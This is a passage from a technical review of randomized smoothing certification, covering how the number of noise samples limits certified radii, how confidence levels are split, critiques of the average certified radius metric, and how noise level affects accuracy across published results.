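The argument applies to every deterministic rule that uses only the vote counts, including the counts for other labels. It also applies to rules that reuse the 100 votes from CERTIFY's first draw, as long as n includes them. These votes raise the limit by less than 0.001σ. The argument does not apply to rules that use other information about f, such as a proven bound on how fast its scores can change, because such information can rule out the linear classifier that causes the failure.

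### Does a separate bound on the runner-up help?

CERTIFY assumes that the runner-up has all the probability not held by the top label. The general formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), allows a separate, smaller upper bound p_B on the runner-up's probability. This can give a much larger radius when the votes scatter over many labels. If p_A is 0.45 and no other label has a probability above 0.10, CERTIFY abstains because p_A is below one half, but the general formula gives a radius of 0.58σ.

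On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, Voráček found an average certified radius of 0.50 with the single bound and 0.61 with separate bounds. Cohen and colleagues justified the single bound by observing that most votes against the top label go to one runner-up, but the size of this gain suggests that the observation holds less well under heavy noise.

When the votes are unanimous, a separate upper bound on the runner-up's probability does not increase the certified radius. The runner-up has zero votes out of n, so its Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 1 − α^(1/n). Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) equals −Φ⁻¹(p), the general formula gives σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), the same limit as before. In practice the result is slightly lower, because both bounds must hold at once and therefore share α. If each gets half of α, the limit for 100,000 samples is 3.79σ.

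Researchers disagree about how many ways α must be split. Voráček splits it in two, between the top label and the runner-up. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) calls this an error, gives a counterexample, and divides α by the number of classes. With α = 0.001 and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each class gets 10⁻⁶, which lowers the maximum radius for 100,000 samples to 3.64σ.

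Splitting α into two shares is enough if a separate draw chooses the top label, as in CERTIFY. The true runner-up is then a fixed label, and an upper bound computed from its own votes fails with probability at most its share of α. That label is unknown, but the rival with the most votes has at least as many as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high. This argument fails if the same votes both choose the top label and estimate its probability.

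Delattre and colleagues also propose a way to split α into fewer shares than there are classes, usually three to five. A first draw of 100 votes sorts the labels into three groups: the top label, the runner-up and all the rest. As long as the rest together have more votes than the runner-up, the method keeps moving their most frequent label into a group of its own. A second draw then gives a lower bound for the top label and an upper bound for each of the other groups.

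In tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with 10,000 samples per image, dividing α among all classes certified more images than the single bound under heavy noise, which scatters the votes across classes, and the grouping method did about as well. Under light noise, the single bound did better, and grouping came close to it.

At the largest radii, the order of the methods depends only on the maximum radius each can certify. With 10,000 samples and σ = 0.5, that maximum is 1.60 for the single bound, about 1.57 or 1.58 for grouping with three to five shares, and only 1.50 for dividing α among 1,000 classes.

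## How much radius is lost when the votes are not unanimous?

Many inputs have certified radii below the sampling limit because some of their noisy copies produce dissenting votes (votes for any label other than the top one). Part of the shortfall comes from p_A itself and the rest from sampling. For an input with p_A = 0.99, sampling reduces the radius by only 0.04σ with 100,000 samples, but by almost 1σ with 100.

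### When are the votes unanimous?

All n votes agree with probability p_A^n, which is close to exp(−n(1 − p_A)) when p_A is near 1. The quantity n(1 − p_A) is the expected number of dissenting votes.

| p_A | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | about 0 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
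| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

When 1 − p_A is well below 1/n, the votes are probably unanimous, so the sampling limit sets the radius and the exact value of p_A hardly matters. With 1,000 samples, inputs with p_A = 0.9999 and p_A = 0.99999 both usually get a radius of 2.46σ, although their exact radii are 3.72σ and 4.26σ.

When 1 − p_A is well above 1/n, the loss comes from ordinary estimation error. The lower confidence bound falls short of p_A by about

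3.09 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n),

where 3.09 is Φ⁻¹(0.999), the number of standard deviations that matches α = 0.001. Voráček draws the line between the two regimes by the size of np(1 − p), which near p = 1 is again the expected number of dissenting votes.

### What does one dissenting vote cost?

With d dissenting votes, the Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of p at which d or fewer dissents have probability α. For d = 1 this means solving

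p^n + n(1 − p)p^(n−1) = α.

At n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the solution is about 1 − 9.2/n, compared with 1 − 6.9/n for unanimous votes.

| Dissenting votes in 100,000 | Certified radius | Radius if p_A equalled the observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.81σ | infinite |
| 1 | 3.74σ | 4.26σ |
| 10 | 3.49σ | 3.72σ |
| 100 | 3.00σ | 3.09σ |
| 1,000 | 2.29σ | 2.33σ |

The first dissenting vote lowers the radius by 0.07σ, about as much as discarding a quarter of the samples from a unanimous vote. With ten dissenting votes, the radius is the same as with 28,600 unanimous votes.

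The last column shows how much of the reduction is due to sampling. With 1,000 dissenting votes, nearly all of the reduction comes from a lower p_A, so a larger sample budget could add little. With one dissenting vote, the certified radius is still 0.5σ below the radius that the observed vote share would give.

### How does the loss shrink with more samples?

When p_A is again 0.99, the exact radius is 2.33σ and 1% of the votes are expected to go to other classes. If exactly 1% do, the certified radius is 1.35σ with 100 samples, 1.98σ with 1,000 and 2.29σ with 100,000. These are 58%, 85% and 98% of the exact radius.

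At n = 100 the certified radius also varies a lot between runs. It is 1.50σ when the votes are unanimous, which happens in 37% of runs, and 1.24σ when there are two dissents, which happens in 18%.

To turn the error in p_A into a loss of radius, multiply it by the slope of Φ⁻¹, which is 1 divided by the normal density φ:

loss ≈ 3.09σ × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)).

For p_A = 0.99, the loss is about 11.5σ/√n, so taking ten times as many samples cuts it to roughly a third. The approximation is good from about 1,000 samples upwards but somewhat overestimates the loss at 100.

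The slope grows quickly as p_A approaches 1. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) calculates that it exceeds 1,000σ at the top of the range. An error of 0.0001 in p_A can then reduce the radius by 0.1σ or more, compared with less than 0.001σ at p_A = 0.9. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the exact Clopper-Pearson formula to show that extra samples add more radius when p_A is high. For instance, going from 50,000 to 100,000 samples adds about 0.015σ at p_A = 0.99 but 0.005σ at 0.51.

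### A formula for the average loss

The most detailed study of small budgets is by Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*. They conclude that one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples commonly reduce the radius by only about 20%. Their formula for the share of the exact radius that n samples retain is

1 − 1.64 z_α/√n.

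The derivation starts by replacing the Clopper-Pearson bound with the normal approximation p_A − z_α√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n). It then replaces Φ⁻¹ with a simple formula that Haim Shore published in 1982,

Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135)/0.1975,

and keeps only the first-order effect of the estimation error. The retained share becomes 1 − 0.135 h(p_A) z_α/√n, where h is a function of p_A alone. Seferis and colleagues describe h as almost constant near 1 and set it to 12.14 for every p_A above 0.8. Multiplying by 0.135 gives the 1.64.

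If every input retains the same share of its radius, the average radius over a dataset retains that share too. The average formula therefore requires only that nearly all inputs have p_A above 0.8, and histograms for several models show most values close to 1. If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the constant is 2 instead of 1.64. The noise level σ cancels out in both cases.

A follow-up paper, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025), relaxes the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7. It defines z_α as Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), which is 3.29 at α = 0.001. A one-sided bound needs only 3.09, so using 3.29 slightly overstates the loss. The predicted shares are then 46% at 100 samples, 83% at 1,000 and 95% at 10,000.

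### What did the experiments find?

Seferis and colleagues tested the formula on the published classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, four for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, each trained for its own noise level. They used every 20th CIFAR-10 image and every 100th ImageNet image, kept α at 0.001, and varied the number of noise samples from 25 to 10,000. They mainly measured the average certified radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. The two loss columns below are calculated from their averages.

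| Dataset and σ | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Loss from 10,000 to 1,000 | Loss from 1,000 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.238 | 19% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 | 17% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 | 14% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 | 13% | 37% |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 | 30% | 38% |
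| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 | 18% | 46% |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 | 24% | 36% |

On CIFAR-10, cutting the number of samples from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces the average radius by slightly less than the summary figure of 20%. Cutting it again to 100 removes more than a third of the remaining radius. Together, the two cuts reduce the average radius by 45% to 49%.

The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because some of them appear to be wrong. The average of 0.602 for 1,000 samples at σ = 0.5 is 28% above the paper's figure for 500 samples, while in every other row going from 500 to 1,000 samples adds 9% to 11%. It is also higher than 1,000 samples allow. The average radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. For standard noise training with 100,000 samples, Sun and colleagues report certified accuracies of 57.2% at radius 0,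 45.8% at 0.5, 37.2% at 1.0 and 28.6% at 1.5. With 1,000 samples, no radius above 1.23 can be certified, so the area is about 0.55 at most. A true value near 0.52 would fit the other rows.

The ImageNet column labeled 10,000 samples probably reports results for 100,000. Its averages of 0.477, 0.734 and 0.875 almost exactly match the 0.476, 0.733 and 0.875 that Sun and colleagues found with 100,000. At σ = 1, their results include 9% of images certified at radius 3.5, which is larger than any radius 10,000 samples can certify. According to the text of the 2024 paper, too, the ImageNet average halves when the number of samples drops from 100,000 to 100.

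This second correction supports the 20% claim. Cutting off the σ = 0.5 curve at 1.60, the limit for 10,000 samples, leaves an area of about 0.66. A fall from 0.66 to 0.52 would be a loss of about a fifth, so reducing the budget to 1,000 samples probably does lower the average radius by around 20% on ImageNet too. With 100 samples, the average is still less than half of its value at the largest budget.

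### Where does the formula fail?

The function h varies widely with p_A. It is 18.7 at p_A = 0.7, falls to 9.6 at 0.95, then climbs to 11.8 at 0.99, 20.6 at 0.999 and 40.5 at 0.9999. It grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. The table below compares the formula with the exact Clopper-Pearson calculation, using the expected number of dissenting votes, or zero where that number is below one.

| Samples n | Formula | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.9999 |
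|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 59% | 58% | 49% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 87% | 85% | 76% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 96% | 95% | 91% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 94% |

For p_A between 0.9 and 0.99, the formula is accurate with 1,000 or more samples. With 100 samples it overestimates the loss for most inputs, and with 25 it predicts a negative radius, although the measured averages are positive. For p_A = 0.9999, it underestimates the loss at every sample count shown. With 10,000 samples, for example, it predicts a loss of 5%, but the actual loss is 16%.

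The formula does not include the sampling limit. As p_A approaches 1, the margin z_α√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n) shrinks to zero, so the approximate lower bound approaches 1 and the predicted radius grows without bound. With 1,000 samples, the formula predicts 83% of the exact radius, which exceeds the 2.46σ that 1,000 samples can certify when p_A is above about 0.9985. Keeping the true h can instead make the formula underestimate the radius, and at p_A = 0.99999 and n = 1,000 the predicted radius is negative.

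The derivation requires p_A to stay below some fixed value less than 1. Even when p_A is below 1, the normal approximation fails if the expected number of dissenting votes is small. At n = 1,000, this includes p_A = 0.999, a common value for a well-trained model on an easy image. The 2025 follow-up treats the requirement as a technicality, on the grounds that a probability of exactly 1 never occurs in practice.

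How much this affects an average radius depends on how many inputs are near the limit. Chen and colleagues took 962 minutes to certify an ImageNet model with σ = 1 using 100,000 samples. A uniform budget small enough to finish in 250 minutes, about 26,000 samples judging by the running times, gave an average radius of 0.917. Sun and colleagues report 0.982 for the same training method with 100,000 samples. By this rough comparison, the smaller budget lost nearly 7%, while the formula predicts a loss of under 2%. The sampling limit falls by 9% between these budgets, from 3.81σ to 3.46σ, which probably explains most of the gap.

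### Which inputs lose the most?

The average certified radius can fall by 20% while the most robust inputs lose far more. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results at σ = 0.5, half of the correctly labelled images have a certified radius of at least 1.5 with 100,000 samples. The largest radius these images can have is 1.23 with 1,000 samples and 0.75 with 100, so with 100 samples each loses at least half of its radius.

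Certified accuracy has the same problem. Seferis and colleagues show that it falls by at most z_α/√n at any radius, or about 10 percentage points for 1,000 samples, if p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. On the real ImageNet curve, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 falls from 28.6% to zero. The follow-up paper gives the bound only for an average over radii, where it agrees with the measurements.

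The least robust inputs can also lose their entire certified radius, though their radii are smaller to begin with. To certify any radius, CERTIFY needs at least 66 votes out of 100 for the top label, or 550 out of 1,000. With 100,000 samples, 50.5% of the votes is enough.

### What are 100 to 1,000 samples enough for?

A small number of noise samples is usually enough to predict a label if no radius is certified. When Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 samples, each prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%.

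It can also be enough to certify a modest radius that the user fixed in advance. If an attacker can only make changes of size up to 1σ, a larger certified radius adds no protection. To certify a radius of 1σ, CERTIFY needs 95% of the votes with 100 samples, about 88% with 1,000, and 84.5% with 100,000. Inputs with p_A of 0.99 or more will therefore nearly always pass with 1,000 samples and usually with 100. Larger sample sizes matter mainly for inputs with p_A between 0.85 and 0.95.

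Using 1,000 samples per input is enough to estimate a model's average radius if a shortfall of around 20% is acceptable. The certificates are still valid, because using fewer samples lowers the radii without raising the failure probability.

Budgets in this range are too small to certify a radius above 2.46σ, the sampling limit for 1,000 samples. They are also unsuitable for comparing very robust inputs or models, whose votes will mostly be unanimous.

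Seferis and colleagues suggest certifying with as few as 100 samples and using their formula to predict the radius a larger budget would certify. This can work when there are enough dissenting votes to estimate p_A. If 90 of 100 votes agree, p_A is probably near 0.9, and a larger budget will probably certify a radius near 1.3σ. If all 100 agree, a larger budget might certify 1.6σ or 3.8σ, and the 100 votes give almost no information about which.

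## How does the limit affect published curves and comparisons?

Papers on randomized smoothing usually plot certified accuracy against the radius. Each curve falls gradually for most of its length and then drops straight to zero. Cohen and colleagues attribute the drop to the sampling limit. All images with unanimous votes get the same radius, so they all stop counting toward certified accuracy at the same point.

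Only a few radii are possible near the end of a curve. With 100,000 samples, an image's certified radius is 3.81σ if every vote agrees and 3.74σ if one vote differs, and no value in between is possible. The curve is therefore flat between these two radii, and its height there is the share of test images for which every vote is correct.

Many images can have certified radii close to the limit. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12, Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 60% at radius 0.25 and zero at 0.5, because the limit is 0.46. At σ = 0.25, they report 25% at radius 0.75 and zero at 1.0. A newer training method from Sun and colleagues raises the certified accuracy at 0.75 to 48%. That radius is 3σ, so for nearly half of the test images, no more than about 100 of the 100,000 noise samples were classified differently from the majority.

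With more noise samples, the certified accuracy curve drops at a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues project an ImageNet curve at σ = 0.25 to other sample sizes, and the largest radius it can reach is 0.80 with 10,000 samples, 0.95 with 100,000 and 1.09 with a million. At small radii, the choice among these sample sizes hardly matters because the estimation error is already small.

The drop also affects which noise level looks best. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, the best model uses σ = 0.5 and has a certified accuracy of 37%. The σ = 0.25 model has a certified accuracy of zero there, but certifying that radius, which is 4σ for this model, takes at least 218,000 samples. The zero is therefore not evidence that the model is less robust at this radius.

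### Checking a reported radius

A reader can check a reported radius by dividing it by σ and comparing the result with the limit for the paper's n and α. This check reveals a misprint in Cohen and colleagues' summary table, which lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5 instead of σ = 1. For the same radius and type of training, Sun and colleagues report 19.4% at σ = 1 and zero at σ = 0.5.

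The misprint also understates the loss in standard accuracy at the larger radius. Next to the 19%, the summary table gives a standard accuracy of 57%, the same as for radius 1.0, but the σ = 1 model has a standard accuracy of 44%.

A radius that passes the check can still be uninformative about the model. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies language models that detect attacks in network traffic, using 200 samples per input, which gives a limit of 1.826σ. For one model and dataset, the median radii at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 are 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826, which match the limit to within rounding. At least half of the inputs must therefore have had unanimous votes. A classifier that ignored its input would get the same three radii, so the fact that they double with σ doesn't show that doubling the noise doubled the robustness.

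### When are radii from different papers comparable?

Many recent papers use 10,000 samples instead of Cohen and colleagues' 100,000, which lowers the limit from 3.81σ to 3.20σ. Examples from 2025 include *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues), *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev) and the tests by Delattre and colleagues.

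Sample sizes vary more in the 2026 papers. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 samples on CIFAR-10 but 1,000 for some experiments on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *RRISE* (2026) runs its standard smoothing baseline with 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 samples.

How much these differences matter depends on the radius in units of σ. The table shows the share of votes an image needs at α = 0.001.

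| Radius | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 88% | 85.3% | 84.5% |
| 2σ | 99.1% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| 3σ | impossible | 99.97% | 99.90% |
| 3.5σ | impossible | impossible | 99.99% |

Up to about 2σ, results with 10,000 and 100,000 samples are comparable, because few images can be certified with the larger number but not the smaller. The canary paper measures accuracy at radius 0.25 with σ = 0.25, which is 1σ, so 10,000 samples are plenty. At 3σ, an image can be certified if about 100 of 100,000 samples are assigned to other classes, but only three of 10,000 can be. Beyond 3.20σ, no image can be certified with 10,000 samples.

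For example, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* tests a classifier that first removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. At σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy is 11% at radius 1.5 and zero at 1.75. Sun and colleagues' study of the average radius reports 4.8% to 23.0% at radius 1.75 for its classifiers with the same σ. The zero follows from using 10,000 samples, so it is not evidence of which classifier is more robust.

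A smaller sample lowers a method's certified accuracy on average, so a method that wins with fewer samples would probably also win with equal samples. Hedayatnia and colleagues compare their results with accuracies from the original papers, including Cohen and colleagues' figures for 100,000 samples. At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 they report 46.6% against 22%, and a larger sample would probably widen the lead. A loss at a radius near 3.20σ would have been inconclusive.

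The number of test images can matter more than n. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify only 100 ImageNet images, and an accuracy near 50% on 100 images has a standard error of 5 percentage points. At radius 1.5, their method's accuracy is 56% and the best competing method's is 49%, a lead of 7 points that is not much larger than the standard error.

A comparison can mislead even when both methods use the same number of samples. Lin and colleagues compare their method with standard smoothing at N = 100,000. Standard smoothing runs the classifier 100,000 times, whereas their method takes 100,000 draws from a probability distribution that approximates the classifier's behaviour. Its confidence bound covers chance variation in those draws but not the error of the approximation.

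### Why does the average certified radius favour easy inputs?

Many papers summarise the curve in one number, the average certified radius (ACR). Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it. They surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customised the model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of the ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

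Their main objection concerns the steep slope of Φ⁻¹ near p_A = 1. The normal density is tiny far out in the tail, so a boundary there has to move a long way to take in a little more probability. The slope of the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), is 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 38σ at 0.99, 297σ at 0.999 and about 3,600σ at the sampling limit for 100,000 samples.

Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the average certified radius (ACR) as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. Raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.45 adds nothing because CERTIFY abstains at both values.

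### A classifier that ignores its input

Sun and colleagues also prove that a useless classifier can reach any ACR. In a dataset with K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the inputs. A classifier that always returns this class has p_A = 1 everywhere, so every correctly labelled input gets the full sampling limit. The ACR is then at least

(σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)),

which grows without bound as n increases. (The sample size in the printed proof has its fraction upside down, but this does not affect the argument.)

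A constant classifier's ACR grows too slowly with the number of samples to matter in most comparisons. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so with 100,000 samples the constant classifier's ACR is 0.38σ. At σ = 1 this is 0.38, compared with 0.53 for a network with ordinary noise training. Reaching 0.53 would take about 150 million samples per image. Increasing σ is an easier way to raise the ACR, because noise doesn't change a constant classifier's predictions. At σ = 2.3 its ACR would be 0.88, above the 0.844 of the best CIFAR-10 network in Sun and colleagues' tests. Comparing ACR only at equal σ prevents a constant classifier from scoring higher just because it uses more noise.

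The sample size can also change the ranking of two classifiers. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers at σ = 1 on a dataset with two equally common classes: a constant classifier, which is right on half of the inputs, and one that is right on every input and has p_A = 0.9. The last row extends their example to 100,000 samples.

| Samples n | ACR of the constant classifier | ACR with p_A = 0.9 on every input |
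|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

### Have training methods neglected hard images?

To see whether this bias has influenced real training methods, Sun and colleagues compared the parameter gradients from easy images (p_A above 0.5) and hard images (p_A below 0.5). Under ordinary noise training, the average gradient for easy images was 0.45 times as large as that for hard images. Under CAT-RS, the existing method with the highest ACR, it was 4.28 times as large.

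They then built a method that deliberately favours easy images. It discards hard images partway through training, trains more often on images with large radii, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify easy images. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with 100,000 samples.

| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
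| Ordinary noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The new method has the highest ACR but correctly labels 9 percentage points fewer images than ordinary noise training. On ImageNet, it achieves 85% to 97% of the ACR gain that the best earlier methods made over ordinary noise training.

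However, ignoring hard images does not always do harm. When Sun and colleagues discarded hard images without making the other two changes, accuracy at radius 0 was 68.4%, almost the same as with ordinary noise training. Accuracy was higher at every other radius they list, for example 29.0% rather than 23.7% at radius 1.0. They also accept that the field has made real progress at large radii.

### Reporting the distribution of p_A

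For a fixed n and α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. When n varies, they recommend estimating p_A for every test image with about 100,000 samples and publishing the distribution. One model is then better than another if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its images has an estimated p_A above that threshold. Often neither model is better at every threshold.

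Readers can use the distribution of p_A across images to work out certified accuracy for a smaller sample without running the model again. For example, Sun and colleagues calculate that certifying radius 0.5 at σ = 1 with 100 samples and α = 0.01 requires a p_A of about 0.81. For their CIFAR-10 model, 31.6% of images reach that value, so this is the expected certified accuracy.

The distribution can also be recovered from a published accuracy curve, but only below the curve's sampling limit. For example, a curve from 10,000 samples cannot show how many of the images with unanimous votes would reach a certified radius of 3.5σ with 100,000 samples.

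### The case for keeping ACR

Hedayatnia and colleagues still report ACR alongside certified accuracy. They argue that certified accuracy describes robustness at particular radii, while ACR indicates overall robustness across the test set. ACR also requires no choice of radius, and it ranks two models correctly whenever one has higher certified accuracy at every radius.

The steep slope of Φ⁻¹ is not a flaw in itself either, because distance limits an attacker and ACR counts every unit of certified distance equally. Sun and colleagues measure improvements in p_A, but raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to the distance the theorem can guarantee. Whether this gain makes up for another image losing its certificate depends on the application. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns to recognise some people.

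ACR becomes less informative as models approach the sampling limit. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Hedayatnia and colleagues report an ACR of 2.886 at σ = 1 with 10,000 samples. No classifier could score above 3.20 with these settings.

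## Can more noise, or another kind of noise, raise the limit?

The sampling limit, σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), is proportional to the noise level σ, so doubling σ doubles the limit without extra samples. But it also lowers accuracy, because f has to classify noisier inputs.

| σ | Limit with 100,000 samples | ImageNet accuracy, older classifier | ImageNet accuracy, newer classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | – |
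| 0.5 | 1.91 | 57% | 74% |
| 1 | 3.81 | 44% | 56% |

Cohen and colleagues trained the older classifier on noisy images. Sun and colleagues tested the newer, diffusion-based classifier in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. The newer classifier is far more accurate at the same σ, but its accuracy still falls by 18 percentage points when σ doubles from 0.5 to 1, compared with 13 for the older one.

For the newer classifier, adding noise lowers accuracy and helps mainly by raising the sampling limit. With 10,000 samples, the limit at σ = 0.5 is 1.60. At radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, certified accuracy is higher with σ = 0.5 than with σ = 1 (34.8% against 29.4% at radius 1.5). At radius 2.0, it is 24.0% with σ = 1 and zero with σ = 0.5, but only because that radius is above the limit for σ = 0.5. The results on CIFAR-10 are similar for these two noise levels. Between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, however, the noisier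 version is already ahead at radius 0.75, which both can reach, so extra noise sometimes does more than raise the limit.

Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. A classifier that works at σ = 0.5 on the small image could therefore work at σ = 2 on the large one, which would raise the sampling limit fourfold. But when a change to the small image is copied to every pixel of the matching blocks in the large one, its l2 norm also grows fourfold, so the larger radius doesn't protect against a more noticeable change.

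### Why too much noise backfires

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) gives a geometric reason for the loss of accuracy. Suppose f returns a certain label only inside a ball of radius R in d dimensions. A Gaussian noise vector has length close to σ√d. Once σ√d exceeds R, even noisy copies of the ball's centre mostly land outside it, and no point can be certified for that label. For a ball of radius 1, this happens at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in 50. The certified radius at the centre rises with σ at first, then falls to zero as σ nears this value.

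Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that if the region for a label lies within this ball, no point in it can be certified at σ = 0.708 or above, whatever the resolution. Real networks do certify images at σ = 1, so their regions must extend well beyond the set of valid images. Training on noisy images helps extend them. When Mohapatra and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.5 to smooth a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained without noise, accuracy was zero on at least eight of the ten classes and 98% on another.

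They also trained CIFAR-10 networks at seven noise levels and reported the ACR and the average radius over only the correctly classified images. Dividing the ACR by this second average gives the approximate accuracy in the table.

| σ | ACR (all images) | Average radius, correct images | Accuracy | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 82% | 68% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 75% | 55% | 89% |
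| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 64% | 42% | 82% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 47% | 21% | 73% |
| 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 35% | 10% | 61% |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 27% | 5% | 53% |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 18% | 1% | 41% |

As σ increases, the average radius among correctly labelled images keeps growing. The average over all images peaks at about 0.5 and then falls, because the networks mislabel more images and each of those counts as zero. By σ = 3, the networks' overall average is below the 0.45 that a classifier giving every image the same label would get with only 100 samples.

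The average radius of correctly classified images also falls further below the sampling limit as the noise grows. It is 2.8σ at σ = 0.12 but 0.6σ at σ = 3, which corresponds to a p_A of about 0.73. At σ = 3, the limit for 100,000 samples is 11.4, and hardly any image can come near it. The main obstacle at this noise level is the classifier's accuracy under noise rather than the number of samples.

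The loss in accuracy is uneven across classes. At σ = 1, one of the networks correctly classified 68% of ships but only 22% of cats. Training on 10 or 25 noisy copies of each image instead of one narrowed the gap slightly, but with 50 copies the accuracy on the worst class fell to 3%.

### Choosing the noise level for each input

Some images tolerate more noise than others, so a rule could pick σ separately for each image. But an attacker who changes the image may also change the σ that the rule picks. The radius theorem compares votes at x and x + δ under the same noise, so it does not apply if σ differs between the two points.

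Sun and colleagues prove that σ only has to be constant near the input. Where σ is constant, σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, as in ordinary smoothing. If σ is constant within distance R_σ of the input and the usual formula gives radius R_c, the label cannot change within the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

R_σ comes from smoothing a second network whose labels are the available noise levels, for example 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This network's own noise level is fixed, so CERTIFY can prove that its choice of σ will not change within some radius. CERTIFY then runs again on the main classifier, using the chosen σ. Each run gets half of α, which lowers the limit for 10,000 samples from 3.20σ to 3.17σ. The second network's noise level is always at least as high as the largest σ it can choose, so its own sampling limit never lowers the maximum further.

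The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with 10,000 samples. Multiscale is an earlier method that uses the largest noise level at which it can certify the input.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
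| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual Randomized Smoothing certifies nearly as many images as a fixed σ = 0.5 at small radii. It also certifies some images at radius 2.0, but fewer than a fixed σ = 1 or Multiscale, probably in part because an image assigned to σ = 0.5 can get a radius of at most 1.59.

Some of the gain comes from extra training. The last row uses a classifier fine-tuned for the chosen noise levels, while the two fixed-noise rows use the original one. With the original classifier, Dual Randomized Smoothing gets 40.4% at radius 1.0 and 28.0% at radius 1.5, beating σ = 1 only at radius 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned version beats σ = 1 at both radius 0.5 (45.3% against 32.2%) and radius 2.0 (6.7% against 4.9%).

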